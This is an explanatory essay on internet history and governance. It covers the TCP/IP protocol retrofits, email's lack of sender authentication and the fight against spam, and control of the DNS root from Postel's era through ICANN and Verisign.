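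In 1991 Louis Pouzin, the French engineer whose datagram design Cerf and Kahn had drawn on, wrote that governments and companies always recommended OSI, but that it was quicker to build a network from one manufacturer's proprietary equipment or to connect mixed systems with TCP. If OSI was also losing to proprietary networks, the number of people already using TCP/IP was not its only problem. OSI probably failed to catch on in the 1980s because of its own delays, while public money ensured that a working alternative was available.

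The installed base became more important in the 1990s. In 1992, internet engineers revolted when their leaders suggested borrowing an OSI protocol to address IP's addressing limits. The dispute also changed how the IETF makes decisions. Bucknall and colleagues report that replacing TCP/IP became effectively impossible once the web took off after 1993.

OSI's defeat may also have affected security, though the evidence is thin. According to a partisan account on CircleID (2019), security specifications from a programme involving NSA staff went into the US government's OSI rules, and the TCP/IP side later borrowed much of this work without credit.

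### Four attempts to change what people already use

A retrofit is a feature, often for security, that engineers add to a protocol already in wide use. Nobody can order such a change on today's internet the way DARPA did in 1983. The adoption figures below come from Bucknall and colleagues, who checked them in October 2026.

| Retrofit | What it adds | Who pays | Who gains | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
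| HTTPS | Encryption between browser and website | Website owners | Mainly visitors | Widespread |
| IPv6 | Far more addresses | Network operators | Mainly networks short of addresses | About 50% of users |
| DNSSEC | Signatures on answers from the naming system | Domain owners, and operators who check the signatures | Users who might receive a forged answer | Below 10% |
| RPKI | Signed records of which network may announce which addresses | Address holders, and operators who check the records | Anyone whose traffic a false announcement could divert | About 50% coverage |

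The web's original protocol, HTTP, sent everything unencrypted. Netscape developed an encrypted version, HTTPS, in the 1990s, and the IETF had published standards for it by 2000. For years its main users were sites that handled payments, because the card industry required it. In 2017 half of the most popular websites still used plain HTTP by default. To switch, owners had to pay for a certificate and go through a notoriously difficult set-up, and they lost almost nothing by staying with HTTP.

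Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread. Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates with much simpler set-up, browsers started warning visitors about unencrypted sites, and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Unencrypted sites had exposed visitors to eavesdroppers, and the warnings meant that the sites' owners now risked losing those visitors. It also helped that a site could protect its visitors as soon as it switched, whatever other sites did. The warnings were effective because a few companies make the browsers that most people use, so adding encryption later depended on the kind of concentrated power that the early design was supposed to do without.

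The IETF standardised IPv6 in 1998 as the successor to IPv4, the original version of IP. Equipment that supports only IPv4 can't process IPv6 packets, so a network that adopts IPv6 usually has to run both. About half of users are on IPv6, so a website that dropped IPv4 would become unreachable for the other half. Early adopters therefore pay to run both protocols, and they save money only when almost everyone else has moved.

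Russell put IPv6 at about 1% of internet traffic in 2013. Traffic and users are different measures, but most of IPv6's growth has clearly come since then. The most likely cause is the shortage of IPv4 addresses, which is worst for networks that are still growing. Organisations with plenty of IPv4 addresses have much less reason to switch to IPv6.

DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers, but these help only if the owner of a name adds them and the server that looks up the name checks them. Suppose that 5% of names have signatures and 30% of users rely on servers that check. If the two are unrelated, only 1.5% of lookups gain any protection. Owners gain little by signing until many more servers check, and server operators have little to check until more owners sign. The IETF published the standards in 2005, and more than twenty years later this deadlock remains.

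**RPKI.** Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another which addresses they can reach. A network can announce, by mistake or on purpose, addresses that belong to someone else and attract their traffic. With RPKI, the holder of the addresses signs a record of who may announce them, and other networks can reject announcements that don't match. The holder's protection again depends on what other networks do, but one large carrier that rejects false announcements also protects the smaller networks behind it. That may be why RPKI has spread much further than DNSSEC. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the delay to organisational obstacles and don't identify any single event that ended it.

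Of the four, DNSSEC comes closest to the lock-in Arthur's model describes. HTTPS escaped lock-in because outsiders changed what each website owner stood to lose, a possibility the model leaves out.

### How the end-to-end design weakened

Network address translation (NAT), another way to deal with the shortage of addresses, spread much faster than IPv6. Engineers introduced it as a temporary solution because, in the early 1990s, they expected addresses to run out by 1994 and had no replacement for IPv4 ready. A home router with NAT gives each device a private address, replaces it with the router's own public address on outgoing packets, and keeps a table showing which device should get the replies.

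That table holds the kind of information that Clark's gateways didn't keep. If the router restarts and loses the table, connections through it can break even though the computers at both ends are still running, which is what fate-sharing was meant to prevent. The router also normally discards any outside packet that doesn't answer an earlier request, because the table has no entry for it. Devices behind the router can therefore use services elsewhere, but outside computers can't connect to services running on those devices.

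Firewalls, which block traffic that looks dangerous, and NAT routers are both middleboxes, devices on the path that do more than forward packets. *This is not how we imagined it* (Ten Oever, 2021) shows how they also made the network harder to change. Many middleboxes reject any traffic they don't recognise. Engineers standardised SCTP, an intended improvement on TCP, for telephone networks in 2000 and adapted it for the internet in 2004. It worked in the laboratory but not across the public internet, because too many middleboxes dropped its packets.

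Google succeeded with a similar protocol called QUIC, which it began developing in 2012. It owned the most popular browser and a worldwide network for delivering content, so it could test QUIC at both ends. Operators who blocked QUIC risked cutting their customers off from Google's search and email. By January 2018 QUIC carried between 2.1% and 9.1% of internet traffic, depending on where researchers measured, and 42.1% of Google's own. QUIC hides much more of each connection from network operators, which restores part of the end-to-end design. Google took it to the IETF so that others could adopt it.

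The language of the early design remained in use despite all this. Ten Oever took part in 11 IETF meetings between 2014 and 2018 and interviewed 25 IETF leaders and RFC authors. Nearly all of them brought up the end-to-end principle. One interviewee blamed the principle's decline on Cisco and its "willing set of co-conspirators called network operators".

### Did the founding principles undermine equality?

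Ten Oever argues that the principles helped cause the damage. Besides end-to-end, the interviewees named openness (anyone can connect and reach anyone else) and permissionless innovation (anyone can introduce a new protocol without asking). Openness brought in so many users that addresses ran short and attacks became a problem. Permissionless innovation then let operators and equipment makers solve those problems with middleboxes. Because the middleboxes broke the end-to-end design, ordinary users and small firms could no longer introduce new protocols. Computers that had once all had the same role were now divided into providers and consumers. Ten Oever adds that engineers' continued talk of the old principles now helps hide this concentration of power.

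Because people can build on the Internet without asking permission, they can also build things that make it harder for others to do so. Nobody had the authority to ban network address translation (NAT), for example, and long-time IETF participants often say that they are "not the protocol police".

The claim that the principles caused the inequality is weaker. Addresses ran short because the designers made them 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion, and longer addresses would have been just as open. The telephone companies' approach to networking would have put operators in control from the start, so a network without these principles might well have been less equal. Ten Oever also points to economic motives, such as operators' desire to control their networks and equipment makers' desire to sell to them. These motives could have produced middleboxes under other principles too.

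The comparison between SCTP and QUIC is also flawed. Google was far more powerful than SCTP's developers, but it also built QUIC on UDP, an old protocol that most middleboxes already let through. SCTP was a new protocol at the level that middleboxes inspect. Browsers now get around part of this obstacle by wrapping SCTP inside UDP for some of the data in video-call applications. Still, browser makers deployed it, which supports ten Oever's narrower point that a new protocol of this kind now needs a large company behind it.

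When engineers wrote in 1984 that all hosts were equal, the hosts belonged to universities, contractors and government agencies, and most people had no access. Ten Oever's interviews and documents show that a connected computer has lost some of its freedom, but not whether people have become less equal. That would be difficult to show for a period in which billions of people gained access.

IPv6 offers a partial test of why home computers stopped accepting incoming connections. If the main reason was the shortage of addresses, they should start accepting connections again where every device has its own public address. If firewalls still block them, fear of attack and operators' interests are more likely explanations. Researchers could compare homes with and without IPv6.

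### What lasted in words, design and use

Of the principles engineers state, end-to-end design and openness have lasted best, though engineers have reordered their priorities. When Clark proposed requirements for a future internet in about 2008, he put security first, resilience (the closest match to the original top goal) second, and economic viability third.

The design has lasted better than the values behind it. IPv4 dates from 1981, and roughly half of users still have no newer version of IP. TCP still stores the state of each connection in the computers at either end, even when a NAT router between them also keeps a record. HTTPS, the most successful of the four retrofits, follows the end-to-end paper's advice by encrypting data in the browser and decrypting it at the website's end. The wartime reasons for making accounting the lowest priority have mostly gone, but IP still has no built-in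 billing.

For users, the goal of easy attachment has succeeded far beyond what the designers planned. A person can connect a phone almost anywhere without knowing what a protocol is. Offering a service from that phone is much harder because the networks it connects through usually block incoming requests, even though the phone has more computing power than many early web servers.

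## Email and the assumption that senders can be trusted

TCP/IP's designers relied on the computers at the ends of a connection to work properly. Email's designers also relied on those computers to identify senders truthfully, because a mail server had to accept what another server reported about who had written a message.

### An exchange between two mail servers

Suppose Smith, who uses a computer called Alpha, writes to Jones and Green, who use one called Beta. Under the rules that Postel published in 1982, Alpha connects to Beta and sends four kinds of command, waiting for a reply to each.

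| Command | What Alpha sends | What Beta has to verify |
|---|---|---|
| HELO | Its own name | Nothing |
| MAIL FROM | The address for error reports | Nothing |
| RCPT TO | A recipient's address, once for each recipient | Whether it can accept mail for that address |
| DATA | The message, including the "From" line that Jones will read | Nothing |

In Postel's version of this example, Beta refuses the copy for Green because it has no user of that name, but it never checks whether Smith exists. A stranger could connect to Beta, greet it as Alpha, give Smith's address in MAIL FROM and type Smith's name in the "From" line, and Jones would see a message from Smith. Postel wrote that the opening greeting was meant to ensure that each computer was talking to the one it thought it was, but neither had any evidence of the other's identity except the name it gave.

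Some of this freedom was useful. For example, an organisation might want error reports to go to a special mailbox, so the MAIL FROM address could legitimately differ from the writer's own.

Any server could send mail to any other without prior arrangement. Servers could also relay messages between other servers, which Postel called an important feature because some computers were on networks that couldn't reach each other directly.

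### The designers had heard of forgery

In *On the Problem of Signature Authentication for Network Mail*, published eight years before SMTP, Thomas (1974) of BBN asked how a recipient could be certain that the name on a message was genuine. He rejected passwords partly because every pair of computers would need its own, which by his formula meant 10,000 passwords for a network of 100 computers.

He proposed instead that each computer reserve a numbered connection point, called a socket, for its official mail program. The receiving computer could see which socket a connection came from, so it could mark mail from the reserved socket as authentic and either refuse other mail or mark it as unverified. Recipients would still have to decide how far to trust the sending computer's own controls. SMTP included no such check. Someone later reposted Thomas's note to a mailing list about a new system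 for authenticating senders, under the title *Back to the future (email path authentication in 1975)* (2005).

Postel had thought about unwanted messages well before he published SMTP in 1982. His *On the Junk Mail Problem* (1975) suggested letting a computer refuse everything from a source that was misbehaving or "simply annoying", though it was about network traffic in general and his main worry was a malfunctioning machine. Word to the Wise's *Email History through RFCs* (2014) traces the first mention of electronic junk mail back further, to October 1973.

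A likely reason for leaving authentication out is that the community could deal with offenders in other ways, as it had done in 1978.

### The mass mailing of 1978

On 3 May 1978, Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker DEC, invited ARPANET users on the US west coast to two product demonstrations. A colleague sent the message from Thuerk's account, using addresses from a printed directory. Columbia Journalism Review's *And that’s the way it was* (2013) puts the number of recipients at 393.

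The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the network, called the mailing "a flagrant violation" of the rule limiting the ARPANET to official government business. According to Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*, the agency also telephoned Thuerk's boss to complain. Templeton reproduces some of the debate that followed on MsgGroup, an early mailing list about email.

Jake Feinler, of the Stanford Research Institute, argued that advertising gave companies on the network an unfair advantage over those that couldn't get access. She wanted users to deal with the problem themselves, since they might otherwise be "saddled with controls". Mark Crispin, at Stanford, compared ARPANET mail to an interoffice memo but would have accepted a more technical message with less of a sales pitch. Richard Stallman, at MIT, defended job advertisements and doubted that the mailing would have bothered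 him. Two days later, after seeing a copy, he changed his mind because of the enormous list of addresses at the top.

They disagreed about advertising, but none of them proposed verifying senders or limiting which servers could write to which. Thuerk hadn't hidden his identity, and the agency knew whom to call. Crispin did see that this would stop working on a commercial network. He wrote that there might be "no way it could be prevented or stopped" there, and that the ultimate solution might be a command to delete the message.

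Templeton thinks the angry reaction probably kept spam away for years. Partridge, in *Free Speech and ARPAnet?*, remembered a vendor being reprimanded for a similar mailing in 1984, but conceded that the DEC story might have influenced the memory. The government's control over access explains the delay at least as well as users' disapproval does. Spam became a serious problem in the 1990s, when restrictions on commercial traffic ended, although the network was also growing very quickly.

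The limits on who could use early email complicate later accounts of its founding values. Templeton (2003), in *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Spam*, recalls wanting a very cheap system in which "anybody could mail anybody". In 1978, however, the only people who could use it were those whom a government agency and its contractors had let in.

### From complaints to blocklists and filters

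Lindberg (1999) reported in *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* that people who complained about spam often found their addresses added to more lists and sold. Recipients and their providers also bore much of the expense. One 10-kilobyte message to 10,000 customers of the same provider took up 100 megabytes, so forty such mailings would fill a typical 4-gigabyte disk.

Many spammers sent their mail through other people's servers, exploiting the relaying that Postel had valued. Lindberg's recommendations, which the IETF published as best current practice, reversed the old norm by requiring mail software to let operators refuse to relay for strangers. Lindberg called unauthorised relaying "theft". He expected only limited success because, even if 99% of servers complied, spammers could use the other 1% or connect directly to each recipient's server.

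Blocklists relied on the connecting computer's IP address, which was much harder to fake than anything in the exchange. Groups such as Spamhaus and SpamCop published addresses that had sent spam, and any server operator could check new connections against their lists. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) recounts that the criteria were fairly clear and senders could ask to be removed. But some lists blocked whole ranges of addresses and shut out innocent senders. In 2003, Templeton wrote that almost everybody who ran a mail server seemed to have a story about getting off a blacklist.

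Filters examine the message itself, at first using patterns that people wrote and later using statistics learned from examples. They also make mistakes, as when AOL, then a very large provider, blocked Harvard's acceptance letters because they arrived in bulk. In the mid-2000s, spammers moved to botnets, which are networks of infected home computers. A million machines could each send one message, which made lists of bad addresses less useful. Large providers were better placed to respond because they could compare the mail arriving in millions of mailboxes.

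### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Engineers meanwhile returned to Thomas's question of whether a message really came from the stated sender.

With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain given in MAIL FROM and checks whether the connecting computer is on it. Forwarding can break this check, because the forwarding server usually isn't listed.

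With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiver checks using a key the signing domain publishes in the DNS. A valid signature shows that the domain vouched for the message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts.

Neither system protects the "From" line by itself. A fraudster who owns crook.example can give that domain in MAIL FROM, pass SPF, and still put a bank's address in the "From" line the recipient reads. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) therefore requires SPF or DKIM to succeed for a domain that matches the "From" line. The bank can also ask receivers to reject messages that fail and to send it reports.

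All three show which domain is responsible for a message, but not whether anyone wants it. Spammers can register a domain and set up all three, so providers still have to judge each domain's reputation.

DMARC came into use without the IETF's approval. It dates from 2012, and its 2015 specification was an independent submission, according to The Rejected Folder's *RFC 9989, 9990, 9991 (May 2026) explained*. The IETF did not put an updated version on its standards track until 20 May 2026, as *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports.

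By then, large providers had made it compulsory for many senders. From February 2024, Google required anyone sending more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. These senders also had to keep spam complaints below 0.3% and make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing mail. Yahoo introduced similar rules, and Microsoft followed for its consumer mail service in 2025. As with browser warnings and HTTPS, a few companies got a retrofit adopted by putting those who didn't adopt it at a disadvantage.

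### Why two large providers matter so much to senders

Berezin found that Google and Microsoft have large shares of mail hosting, but the market scores only about 0.08 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, even if every other provider is assumed to be as large as the third-largest. That is below the 0.10 at which US competition authorities start to call a market moderately concentrated.

The index doesn't reflect a sender's position well, though. A customer who dislikes Google can switch providers, but anyone writing to a Google customer needs Google to accept the message. A sender whom Google rejects loses access to more than a fifth of popular domains, however many other providers there are. Counting domains also understates the reach of personal mail services, since gmail.com counts as one domain despite its enormous number of users.

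### Better inboxes and fewer ways to object

Gamba and colleagues argue that email users gained better inboxes while the organised capacity to challenge filtering collapsed. In their view, to mount such challenges people must be able to judge the system from public information, have their own infrastructure on which to act, and have a formal way to contest decisions.

On their account, the early blocklists met all three. Operators could observe which addresses sent spam, apply a shared list on their own servers, and argue about it in public forums. From about 2006, the large providers relied more and more on classifiers, programs trained to separate spam from wanted mail, using data that only the providers held. Senders often couldn't learn why a message hadn't arrived. The main industry forum for anti-abuse standards, M3AAWG, restricted its membership and kept its proceedings private.

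The rival explanation is that spam classifiers improved faster than spammers' ways of evading them. Templeton's 2008 update supports this. It reports that botnets had undermined methods based on volume, anti-spam laws had done little, and better filters had left many people with fairly clean mailboxes. Gamba and colleagues accept that classifiers coped better with large volumes of changing spam, but they say this explanation leaves out the loss of political capacity. The study they cite on this point is about ad blocking, so they don't really address the strongest version of the rival explanation.

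That version would include a good reason for secrecy. If a provider published exactly what its filter looked for, spammers would adjust their messages to get through. Public information helps both honest critics and attackers, and Gamba and colleagues don't say how to give it only to the critics.

"Collapsed" may also be too strong. Spamhaus still publishes blocklists, and the people who argued over the early lists were mostly server administrators. Ordinary users had little say in the 1990s either.

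The arms race explains the change of method well, but not why a legitimate sender should have no effective appeal, since blocklist operators managed to hear appeals while fighting spammers. Gamba and colleagues say they can't tell from their cases whether cleaner inboxes required the loss of organised challenge. A large provider could test this by giving a random group of rejected senders a reason and a human review, then measuring whether more spam got through.

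### What lasted in email

The ideal that anyone can write to anyone is still popular, and Templeton defends unsolicited and anonymous messages as part of it. The early objection to advertising has survived much less well. US and European laws now distinguish lawful commercial email from spam, and mailbox providers write rules for sending marketing mail properly.

The 1982 exchange is almost unchanged. The IETF has approved a revised SMTP as a full Internet Standard, and a sender can still state any address. Engineers added the main checks on that address around the protocol, mostly through DNS records. Operators also trust the greeting much less than they did. *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, 2026) describes refusing mail from a server whose stated name doesn't match its IP address as established practice. Relaying mail for strangers, which was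 normal in 1982, is now a sign of a badly run server.

Spam bothers users much less than it did in the mid-2000s, although the best-equipped criminals have turned to targeted fraud. People can still receive a message from a stranger without having approved the sender. Someone who sets up a new mail server can still connect to Google's, but Google decides whether messages from the new server reach the inbox, and the sender may never find out why one didn't.

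## The Domain Name System and control of the central list

The DNS has a single list at the top, and whoever edits it decides which endings, such as .org or .fr, exist for everybody. This power comes from the system's design, whereas Google's power over email comes from its huge number of users.

### A lookup from the root down

Suppose someone types www.example.org into a browser. The browser asks a resolver, a server that looks up names for users and often belongs to their internet provider. A resolver with no stored answers takes three steps:

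1. It asks a root server, which returns the addresses of the servers for .org.
2. It asks a .org server, which returns the addresses of the servers for example.org.
3. It asks an example.org server for the address of www.example.org and passes that to the browser.

A DNS resolver stores each answer for a while, so it seldom needs to query the root servers. The root servers all hold copies of one file, the root zone, which lists every top-level domain and the servers responsible for it. If the editor of that file deleted .org, every name ending in .org would stop working as the stored answers expired.

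Anyone can set up a rival root, but few people would use it. Resolvers find the root servers through a short list of addresses, and much resolver software comes with that list built in, according to IANA's *Root Servers*. If a rival persuaded the operators of 2% of resolvers to change the list and then sold names under a new ending, those names would not work for anyone who relied on the other 98%. Few businesses would buy them, and other operators would have little reason to switch.

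By contrast, only twelve organisations run the root servers, and they could bypass the editor by agreeing to copy the file from somewhere else. Several did so in January 1998.

### Feinler's office and the quarrel over host names

The ARPANET had no such hierarchy. Its sites were numbered in order of installation, so UCLA was 1 and Utah was 4, and each site kept its own list of names for the others. *The problem of future users* (Malcic, 2016) draws on the archives of the Network Information Center (NIC), the office at the Stanford Research Institute that kept the network's records. The archives include a directory that Jake Feinler, who ran the office, wrote by hand in June 1973 to track which sites were online and whom to telephone at each.

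In 1971 Peggy Karp of the MITRE Corporation proposed a standard list of names for the network's computers. Robert Braden of UCLA objected that it would impose "systems programmers' midnight decisions" on all future users. Karp's name for UCLA didn't identify a specific computer, and her name for the Network Information Center's machine, SRIARC, referred to a department, although everybody called the machine the NIC. The group settled on a format that Jon Postel, then a graduate student, had suggested, in which the institution's name was followed by the computer's. The NIC agreed to keep the official list.

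This gave one office authority over names long before anyone could make money from them. Few people seem to have objected, probably because somebody had to keep the list and the NIC already kept records of everything else.

### How much the design settled

Malcic argues that one of three later choices that shaped how people would govern the internet was to write addresses as a series of fields, from the general to the specific. Postel proposed this in 1977, and it let designers add new levels without disturbing the old ones. In 1982 Clark was working with a guideline of at most 1,000 networks, or perhaps 25,000 computers. By the end of September 2026, people had registered 411.6 million domain names, according to CircleID's *DNIB Reports 411.6 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q3 2026* (2026).

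The designers also chose generic categories for the top-level domains. An early proposal used the names of networks, such as ARPA, but by 1984 they had agreed on GOV, EDU, COM, MIL and ORG. These categories described kinds of organisation that existed outside the network and could take in newcomers.

Finally, they made authority hierarchical. In Mockapetris's 1983 design, a name server had authority over its whole domain until it delegated a part to another server, whose administrator had to register with the administrator above.

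Some early arrangements failed. The designers wanted each domain to have a "responsible person" with the power to deal with computers that caused problems. The NIC used the same title for the people who approved access to the network, and organisations gave the job to vice presidents and senior researchers. Many let their own passwords expire and then couldn't renew anyone else's. Feinler called the scheme "an administrative nightmare", and by the end of 1986 the NIC had passed the work to the administrators of individual computers. Malcic treats this as a failure of the domain system's model of authority, though the memos he quotes are mostly about passwords, and in 1994 every domain still had to have an administrative and a technical contact.

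Malcic concludes that these choices prepared the way for the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit organisation that has coordinated the system since 1998. This is a convincing explanation of why a central authority exists, since a tree of names with one root needs somebody to edit the root. But the design didn't determine who that would be, and a government agency or treaty organisation could have done the job with the same software. Malcic accepts that the political and commercial disputes of the 1990s help explain why ICANN got the job.

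### Postel and the duty to serve

Postel largely controlled the root until 1998. He ran the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) from the University of Southern California (USC), under a contract with the Defense Department. He and Mockapetris set up the first root server there in 1984. According to RSSAC's *History of the Root Server System* (2016), a draft history by ICANN's advisory committee on the root servers, organisations that wanted to run one asked him. He agreed when Network Solutions, the company with the government contract to register names, asked in about 1993, and again when the Internet Software Consortium, which maintained the most widely used name server software, asked in 1994.

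In January 1997 he added four more, bringing the total to thirteen, the most that would fit in a 512-byte reply. Colleagues recalled that he looked for regions that needed a server, and for operators with good connections and wide local support who would answer every query without filtering. One of the four went to RIPE NCC, the European address registry, and another to WIDE, a research project in Japan.

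*Domain Name System Structure and Delegation* (Postel, 1994) set out the principles behind this work. It described domain managers as "trustees" with "a duty to serve the community", and called concerns about "rights" and "ownership" inappropriate. Managers had to apply the same rules to every applicant and couldn't favour the customers of a related business. If two people claimed the same name, the registry's only role was to give them each other's contact details. In practice, the first to apply usually got the name.

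For countries, Postel used an existing list of two-letter codes from the International Organization for Standardization, so that IANA wouldn't have to decide what counted as a country. Each code had a manager, with at least an administrative contact living in the country. When people disagreed about who the manager should be, IANA generally waited for them to agree and stepped in only if the manager had seriously misbehaved.

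These rules suited a time when names were free and universities or research networks did much of the work. They also left a great deal to Postel's judgement. Parties who couldn't agree could go to a review board, but IANA had set it up.

### The redirection of January 1998

Names soon became valuable. According to Gilmore (2025) in *Jon Postel's papers*, the defence contractor SAIC bought Network Solutions in 1995 for $4.7 million, and the National Science Foundation then let the company charge $50 a year for names that had been free. John Gilmore was on the board of the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports internet standards, and belonged to CORE, a group that wanted to break Network Solutions' monopoly. CORE signed up almost a hundred companies to sell names under seven new top-level domains.

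CORE needed those domains in the root zone. Postel had the authority to add them, but the other root servers copied the zone file from the "A" server, which Network Solutions ran. Gilmore says Postel feared the company would refuse to publish the additions.

On 28 January 1998, Postel emailed root server operators asking them to copy the file from IANA's own server. The contents were identical, so the change did not affect lookups. Tech Monitor reported at the time that five of the twelve other servers had switched, while the Internet Hall of Fame puts the number at eight. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, spoke to Postel by phone, and on 3 February Postel told the operators to switch back.

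Postel told the press that the change had been a test. Simon (2002) published the messages, which Postel had sent him, in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?* The instruction of 28 January doesn't mention a test or a return to the old arrangement. Postel called the change "a small step" towards IANA editing and publishing the root itself. Simon also has a taped interview in which Magaziner says that Postel proposed the word "test" during the call as a way to save face.

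Some of Postel's colleagues remember it differently. Dave Crocker, the email pioneer, said Postel had been clear for weeks about needing a way around Network Solutions if it "went rogue". In *Jon Postel's papers*, Carpenter (2025) agrees with another colleague that Postel wanted to show that the root could move easily if operators trusted the person asking. Carpenter also says Postel wasn't a man for power plays.

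Postel's instruction deserves more weight than the memories because he wrote it before the government objected. It reads like the start of a permanent transfer, but that doesn't necessarily mean he wanted personal power. He may have thought IANA already had the authority and wanted to use it while he could.

Several operators trusted Postel enough to change the source of the root when he emailed them, but that trust could not keep the change in place once the US government, his funder, objected. The government had it reversed within a week, even though Magaziner said publicly that IANA had been within its rights. *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (Donelan, 2003) records that Becky Burr, a Commerce Department official, complained to the Associated Press that Postel had acted without consulting the government.

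### ICANN and the end of the US contract

The government's plan led to the creation of ICANN later that year. Postel worked on its bylaws but died on 16 October 1998, before ICANN had properly begun work.

ICANN soon abandoned one of his rules by adopting a procedure that lets trademark owners have a domain name cancelled or transferred to them without going to court. Malcic cites the scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who listed four pressures that led to ICANN's creation: trademark disputes, the registration monopoly, the status of country codes and the demand for new top-level domains.

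The Commerce Department kept a contract with ICANN for IANA's work until 30 September 2016. Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector* reports that a judge in Texas rejected a last-minute challenge from four state attorneys general on the day the contract expired. Opponents said the government was giving away US property without lawmakers' consent. Postel had called this kind of claim inappropriate in 1994. ICANN now answers to businesses, registries, users and governments.

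Postel intended his "small step" to lead to IANA maintaining the root zone file, but Verisign, which bought Network Solutions in 2000, still maintains it. IANA, now part of ICANN, processes requests to change the root zone.

### Who runs the root servers

The table compares the operators in late 1997, from RSSAC's history, with IANA's current list.

| Server | Late 1997 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| A and J | Network Solutions | Verisign, which bought it |
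| B | USC | USC |
| C | PSINet | Cogent, which bought PSINet's main US assets |
| D | University of Maryland | University of Maryland |
| E | NASA | NASA |
| F | Internet Software Consortium | The same body, slightly renamed |
| G | US Defense Department, through contractors | US Defense Department |
| H | US Army | US Army |
| I | NORDUnet, a Nordic university network | Netnod, by agreement with NORDUnet |
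| K | RIPE NCC | RIPE NCC |
| L | USC | ICANN, which took over IANA's work |
| M | WIDE | WIDE |

Each root server still has the operator it had in 1997 or that operator's successor. Earlier operators had been easier to replace. The Stanford Research Institute and a US Air Force group both ran root servers in 1990, but neither did by 1995.

Postel's death seems to have affected who ended up running the J and L root servers. He had placed J with Network Solutions and L at USC temporarily, and meant to move them as he had moved K and M. RSSAC says that after he died nobody was there to continue the moves, so J stayed where it was and L went to ICANN with the rest of IANA.

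Anycast, which lets many machines in different places share one address, also reduced the pressure to reassign the servers. Operators have increasingly used it since 2002, and the twelve organisations now have thousands of sites, according to the Root Server Operators' *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026). A country can therefore have a root server nearby without having any say in who runs it.

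Nobody has formally taken over Postel's role of choosing root server operators. On 18 February 2026, 27 years after his death, a working group of operators, registries and engineers approved a proposed governance structure. Verd (2026) reported the approval to ICANN in *Root Server System Governance Working Group (GWG) Deliverables*.

### Who profits from .com

The .com registry has also stayed in the same line of succession, passing from Network Solutions to Verisign. At the end of June 2026, .com had 166.6 million domain names, or 41% of the world total, according to Verisign's *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 401.6 Million Domain Name Registrations* (2026).

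The US government gave up its contract over the root in 2016 but kept a separate agreement with Verisign that dates from 1992. That agreement caps the wholesale price of a .com name at about $10 a year and allows 7% increases in four of the six years to November 2030, which could take the price to about $13. *The .com Cooperative Agreement* (2024), from NTIA, the Commerce Department agency responsible, says a lower price would be in the public interest. NTIA spent months trying to negotiate one, but any change needs Verisign's consent, and the agreement renewed automatically.

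Verisign, a company with shareholders, now holds the role Postel called "trustee" for the largest domain, under a contract that is very hard to take away. Its revenue in 2024 was $1.56 billion, according to its *2025 Proxy Statement, 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

### Country codes and early address blocks

Early country-code managers had less protection, because governments came to care about who ran their national domains. Robert Elz, a programmer at the University of Melbourne, had run Australia's .au since 1986. Under Postel's 1994 rules, both the old and the new manager were supposed to consent to a transfer. But in 2001 ICANN transferred .au without Elz's consent to a new industry body that had the Australian government's support. ICANN could therefore set the rule aside when a government wanted a change, though one case can't show how many early managers lost their positions.

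Early recipients of IP addresses did better than later ones. IANA's work included allocating these addresses, and a few early institutions got blocks of about 16.8 million each, or 1/256 of all IPv4 addresses. Stanford gave its block back in about 2000. MIT kept its block until 2017, when it announced that it would sell roughly half, and Amazon bought many of the addresses. MIT had received them for free, but they had become valuable because the supply ran short.

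### What new top-level domains changed

In 1994 Postel thought it "extremely unlikely" that anyone would create top-level domains beyond the generic ones and country codes. ICANN has since allowed hundreds, most from 2013 onwards. It received another 1,615 applications in its 2026 round, according to ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026). CircleID's *From Apps to Agents* reports that the most contested ending is .agent.

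Newer top-level domains have not displaced the early ones. In mid-2026, .com and .net accounted for 45% of all domain names and country codes for 37%. All other domains, including old ones such as .org, made up the remaining 18%. A business that moves from an established .com address has to tell its customers and change its links, and many people still try .com first.

The applicants also come mostly from richer regions. Of the 481 in the 2026 round, 198 are in North America, 9 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 7 in Africa.

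### Capture or continuity?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, gave the best-known account of institutional capture in *Ruling the Root* (2002). He argued that control of the root gave leverage over everyone who needed a name, and that a coalition of technical community leaders, trademark owners and large technology companies organised early enough to shape ICANN around its own interests. Ordinary domain name holders had no comparable organisation. Trademark owners gained a worldwide procedure for disputes, and their fear of new domains helped keep names scarce.

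Gilmore also thinks that private interests won, but he disagrees with Mueller about who lost. He says Network Solutions and its owner defeated Postel and the Internet Society, whereas Mueller counts Postel and the Society among the people who built the new regime. Both descriptions are probably right. CORE never got its seven domains, and Postel failed to move the root, but the technical community did get a private non-profit organisation instead of direct government control. Gilmore is also partisan and not always careful. For example, he puts the wholesale price of a .com name at around $15, about 50% more than NTIA's figure.

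Defenders of continuity argue that the system works. In SSAC (2025), ICANN's security committee credits the root server operators with an "exemplary uptime record" and values their independence from one another. RSSAC adds that having government agencies, universities, companies and non-profit bodies as operators has prevented any single party from capturing the system. NTIA likewise cites Verisign's reliability as a reason to let it keep running .com.

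This argument is strong for the root servers. Twelve organisations with different owners are hard to coerce, and replacing one carries some risk for little obvious gain. The argument is much weaker for .com. Verisign may run the registry very well, but a competitor might be able to do the same for less, and nobody has put the contract out to tender to find out. Most of the praise also comes from bodies with a stake in the present arrangement.

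### Which of Postel's rules survived

The language of service has lasted. When the root server operators first met as a formal group, two months after Postel's death, they promised to run their servers "for the common good of the Internet". NTIA still calls Verisign a "responsible steward".

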